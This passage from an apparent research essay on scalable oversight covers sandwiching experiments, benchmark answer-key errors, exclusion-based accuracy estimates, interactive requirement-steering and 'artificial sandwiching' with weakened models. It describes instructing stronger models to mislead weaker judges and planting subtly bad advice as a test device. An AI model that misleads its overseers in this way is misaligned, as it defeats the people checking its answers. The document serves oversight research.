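Researchers can save effort by including more questions that the model gets wrong. But people who see errors in one of every four answers will probably be more suspicious than people who see them in one of every 25, so their success may not carry over to ordinary use. Researchers can also produce as many errors as they like by assigning the model wrong answers to argue for, as in ordinary consultancy. However, a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot, because whatever misled the model could also mislead a person.

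### Faulty answer keys

Both measures also depend on knowing which of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 40 of 1,000 questions. A model that correctly solves 75% of the other 960 will make 240 real errors, and researchers will also mark it wrong on up to 40 questions because of the key. Up to one in seven of its apparent errors will then come from the key. If the model improves to 96%, it will make only about 38 real errors, and up to about half of its apparent errors will come from the key. The cases marked wrong therefore become less useful for studying oversight as the model improves.

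Chandra and colleagues first judged that GPT-6 Astra had failed several of their physics problems besides the one it finally missed. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected them, the model's answer was right every time. A non-expert who had accepted those answers would have been right, but scoring against the original key would have counted each acceptance as a failure of oversight.

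Ansari and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in their physics audit. They examined 98 questions from Humanity's Last Exam on which GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong at every attempt.

| Reason for the wrong mark | Questions |
|---|---|
| Faulty question or listed answer | 86 |
| Correct answer that the marking program failed to recognise | 4 |
| Real error by the model | 8 |

If the original answer key marks 100 of a model's answers wrong but only eight are real errors, an evaluator with perfect judgement might reject only those eight. This evaluator would appear to have caught 8% of the model's mistakes when scored against the key.

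Correcting the answer key introduces bias if researchers review only the questions the model failed. After the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Deleting 86 failed questions from a set of 202 would raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%, so the deletions alone can account for the rise. The deletions were justified if the questions were defective. But nobody looked for defective questions on which the model's answer happened to match the key, so the new score may be somewhat too high.

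A mistake is especially hard to find when the answer key and the tested model share it, because the answers agree and nobody has a reason to check. This could happen with *TheoPhysEval*, since some of the physicists who contributed to it had used AI tools to help solve their own problems.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided the one-sided selection in *HLE-Verified* by reviewing all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or listed answer had been wrong. The reviewers still relied partly on AI. They flagged doubtful cases by comparing several models' repeated attempts with the listed answers, but experts made the final decisions.

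Even carefully made question sets have similar flaws. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that an update the following month addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Models now help check the experts' answers, which reverses the roles in a sandwiching study.

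LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of GPQA Diamond's questions, or about 16, may be invalid. GPT-6 Astra misses only about seven questions, so if the estimate is right, it gives the listed answer to at least nine invalid ones. Some of these may be answerable despite a slip in the wording. On others, the model may have learned the listed answer in training or predicted the writer's mistake. Most of the seven misses could be due to faulty questions, which would make the seven nearly useless for testing whether people can catch a model's mistakes.

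Question writers can keep an advantage over a stronger solver by starting from the answer. In the one physics problem that no model solved, the solver is given a curve and must find an equation that would produce it. The writer started with the equation, so did not have to work backwards from the curve. The answer key therefore rests on a fact that the solver lacks, and the writer does not need to reason better than the model. Chandra and colleagues admit that the solution also plays on the problem's wording, so some of the difficulty may come from that.

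Epoch AI suggests another way to avoid relying on experts, which is to set open problems whose solutions a program can check. This works well for testing models but is less useful for sandwiching, because people don't need to judge an answer that a program can verify.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

Some questions span several fields, so no single expert can answer them, but a specialist may still rule out one of the options. A cardiologist might be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) showed how to estimate a model's accuracy from such exclusions.

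Each question has K options, each belonging to a different specialist. The researchers pick one specialist at random and ask whether that person's option is the answer. They learn the answer if the specialist says yes, and otherwise they can rule out that option, which is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones.

If the model's answer is right, it can never be the option that the specialist ruled out. If it is wrong, it is one of the K − 1 wrong options, and has a 1 in K − 1 chance of being the one ruled out. With four options, the specialists will therefore expose a third of the model's errors, and the researchers can multiply the number exposed by three. In general, if q is the share of these questions on which the model avoids the excluded option, then:

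accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose specialists rule out one option on each of 100 four-option questions, and the model picks the excluded option on five of them. Then q, the share of questions on which the model avoids the excluded option, is 0.95, and the model's estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85. The five known errors imply about 15 in total, but the other ten remain unidentified.

An exclusion carries less information than a full answer, so researchers need more of them. To match the precision of n full answers, they need n(1 + (K − 2)/A) exclusions, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about 3.4 times as many for four options and 85% accuracy, and 71 times as many for 16 options and 20% accuracy. Yin and colleagues used Japanese financial reports with 16 industries as the options, and a single estimate from exclusions alone had a standard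 deviation of about 16 percentage points.

The researchers generated the exclusions from known answers instead of asking real specialists, so every exclusion was correct. Real specialists will make mistakes. The formula magnifies these mistakes, and they do at least as much harm as errors in an ordinary answer key. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time on four-option questions, but specialists fail to recognise the right answer in their own field 8% of the time. About 2.6% of the exclusions will then rule out the right answer, and the estimate of the model's accuracy will fall to about 88%.

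The method helps when evaluators are missing facts, because each specialist contributes knowledge that the others lack and nobody has to understand the whole problem. It helps little when the difficulty is reasoning, such as working out how findings from two fields fit together. It also needs answer options that fall in different fields. The four options of a typical GPQA chemistry question all belong to chemistry, so it is not obvious which specialist could rule out just one. Finally, the method measures a model's average accuracy over many questions, which is useful to a developer but doesn't help an evaluator decide whether to accept a particular answer.

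Developers could still use such an average to choose between systems. Yin and colleagues had a program search for ways to combine model calls, guided by scores based on exclusions. The systems it found outscored several hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts.

### Steering by small choices

In software projects, people often have to judge whether a model has understood what they want. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested a way for non-experts to guide a model before it starts work. If someone asks for a recipe-sharing website, for example, the system divides the project into a tree of smaller topics, such as page design or user accounts, and asks the person to choose between or rank a few options on each. The person can also reply that they don't know or don't care. After each topic, the system summarises the person's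 preferences and revises the remaining questions. At the end, a model writes a detailed list of requirements.

The researchers prepared lists of requirements based on 37 real websites and treated each list as what the user secretly wanted. They scored the model's document by the share of these requirements it met.

| Model writing the document | No conversation | Free conversation | Small choices |
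|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

The small choices gave the best result with every model, but the gain varied a lot. Gemini scored 0.554 with them and 0.359 after a free conversation, which is the paper's headline improvement of 54%. Gemini's document was worse after the free conversation than with no conversation, so the gain over no conversation was only 19%.

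A language model with the full list of requirements simulated the users in this comparison, and another model did the scoring. A real person with a vague idea of a website may not know which option they prefer until they see it working. Zhou and colleagues also tried the system with one real non-expert on ten cases, and the scores again rose as the person answered more questions. One person is too few to show how well the system would work for others.

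The system mainly reduces how much reasoning people have to do at once. They never have to keep a whole software project in mind or notice what a long document leaves out. The options also supply some facts, such as the existence of features a person has never heard of and so couldn't ask for. But the person depends on the model for those facts, and someone without software experience is unlikely to notice if it leaves out the best option. Zhou and colleagues also warn that early misunderstandings may grow as the system builds on them.

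This redesign partly removes the need for experts who are better than the model, because users are the authorities on what they want. Someone who wants a plain recipe page has the final say on that, however capable the model is. That authority doesn't extend to whether the website's code is secure, which small choices about requirements don't test.

The researchers also trained a model to ask better questions by penalising it whenever the simulated user replied "don't care". The share of requirements met rose by only about one percentage point. Adding rewards based on the true requirements brought the total gain to three or four points. Feedback from the non-expert alone therefore gave a small part of the benefit of feedback from someone who knew the right result.

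### Weak models in place of non-experts

Samuel Bowman has suggested speeding up sandwiching by replacing the non-expert with a deliberately weakened model, which Bowman calls "artificial sandwiching". For example, a small model could judge a debate between two stronger ones, or a model that can read only a short passage could question another that has read the whole text. An experiment with people usually takes several weeks to set up, while one with models may take a few hours.

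The approach also eases both problems described above. Researchers can choose a model that performs well below the experts and have a still weaker model supervise it. In *TheoPhysEval*, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 problems with web access, which left 23 errors to catch, compared with one for GPT-6 Astra. The answer key is also more reliable now, because the comparison with Astra led the experts to correct it. And because models can attempt thousands of questions at little expense, researchers can collect samples large enough to study rare errors.

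Bowman points out that if the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one should simply ask the stronger one for the answer and accept it, so the experiment would not test oversight. Researchers can prevent this by instructing the stronger model to mislead, as many debate experiments do, or by having it give bad advice at random. A commenter on Bowman's idea suggested a chess assistant that sometimes recommends a subtly losing move, which a weak player would not recognise. Researchers would then know which advice was bad without needing a human expert to find it. But planted errors may not resemble the mistakes or deceptions of a future model.

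Artificial sandwiching could study either gap, depending on how researchers weaken the supervisor. They can hide part of a text from a capable model, which removes facts without weakening its reasoning, or give the full text to a small model that has the facts but reasons poorly. Comparing the two supervisors on the same questions would come close to the 2×2 experiment described earlier, and would be much easier than running it with people, because researchers can't remove what a person already knows.

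Results from artificial sandwiching may not apply to people. Carro and colleagues found that debate helped human judges correct their beliefs but did not help weaker AI models. If researchers had run that experiment only with models, they might have abandoned a method that works for people. A method that works for a weak model could also fail for a person who gets tired, skims a long answer or begins with a false belief. Artificial sandwiching is therefore most useful for choosing which methods to try on people, though researchers who use it this way may still reject some good ones.
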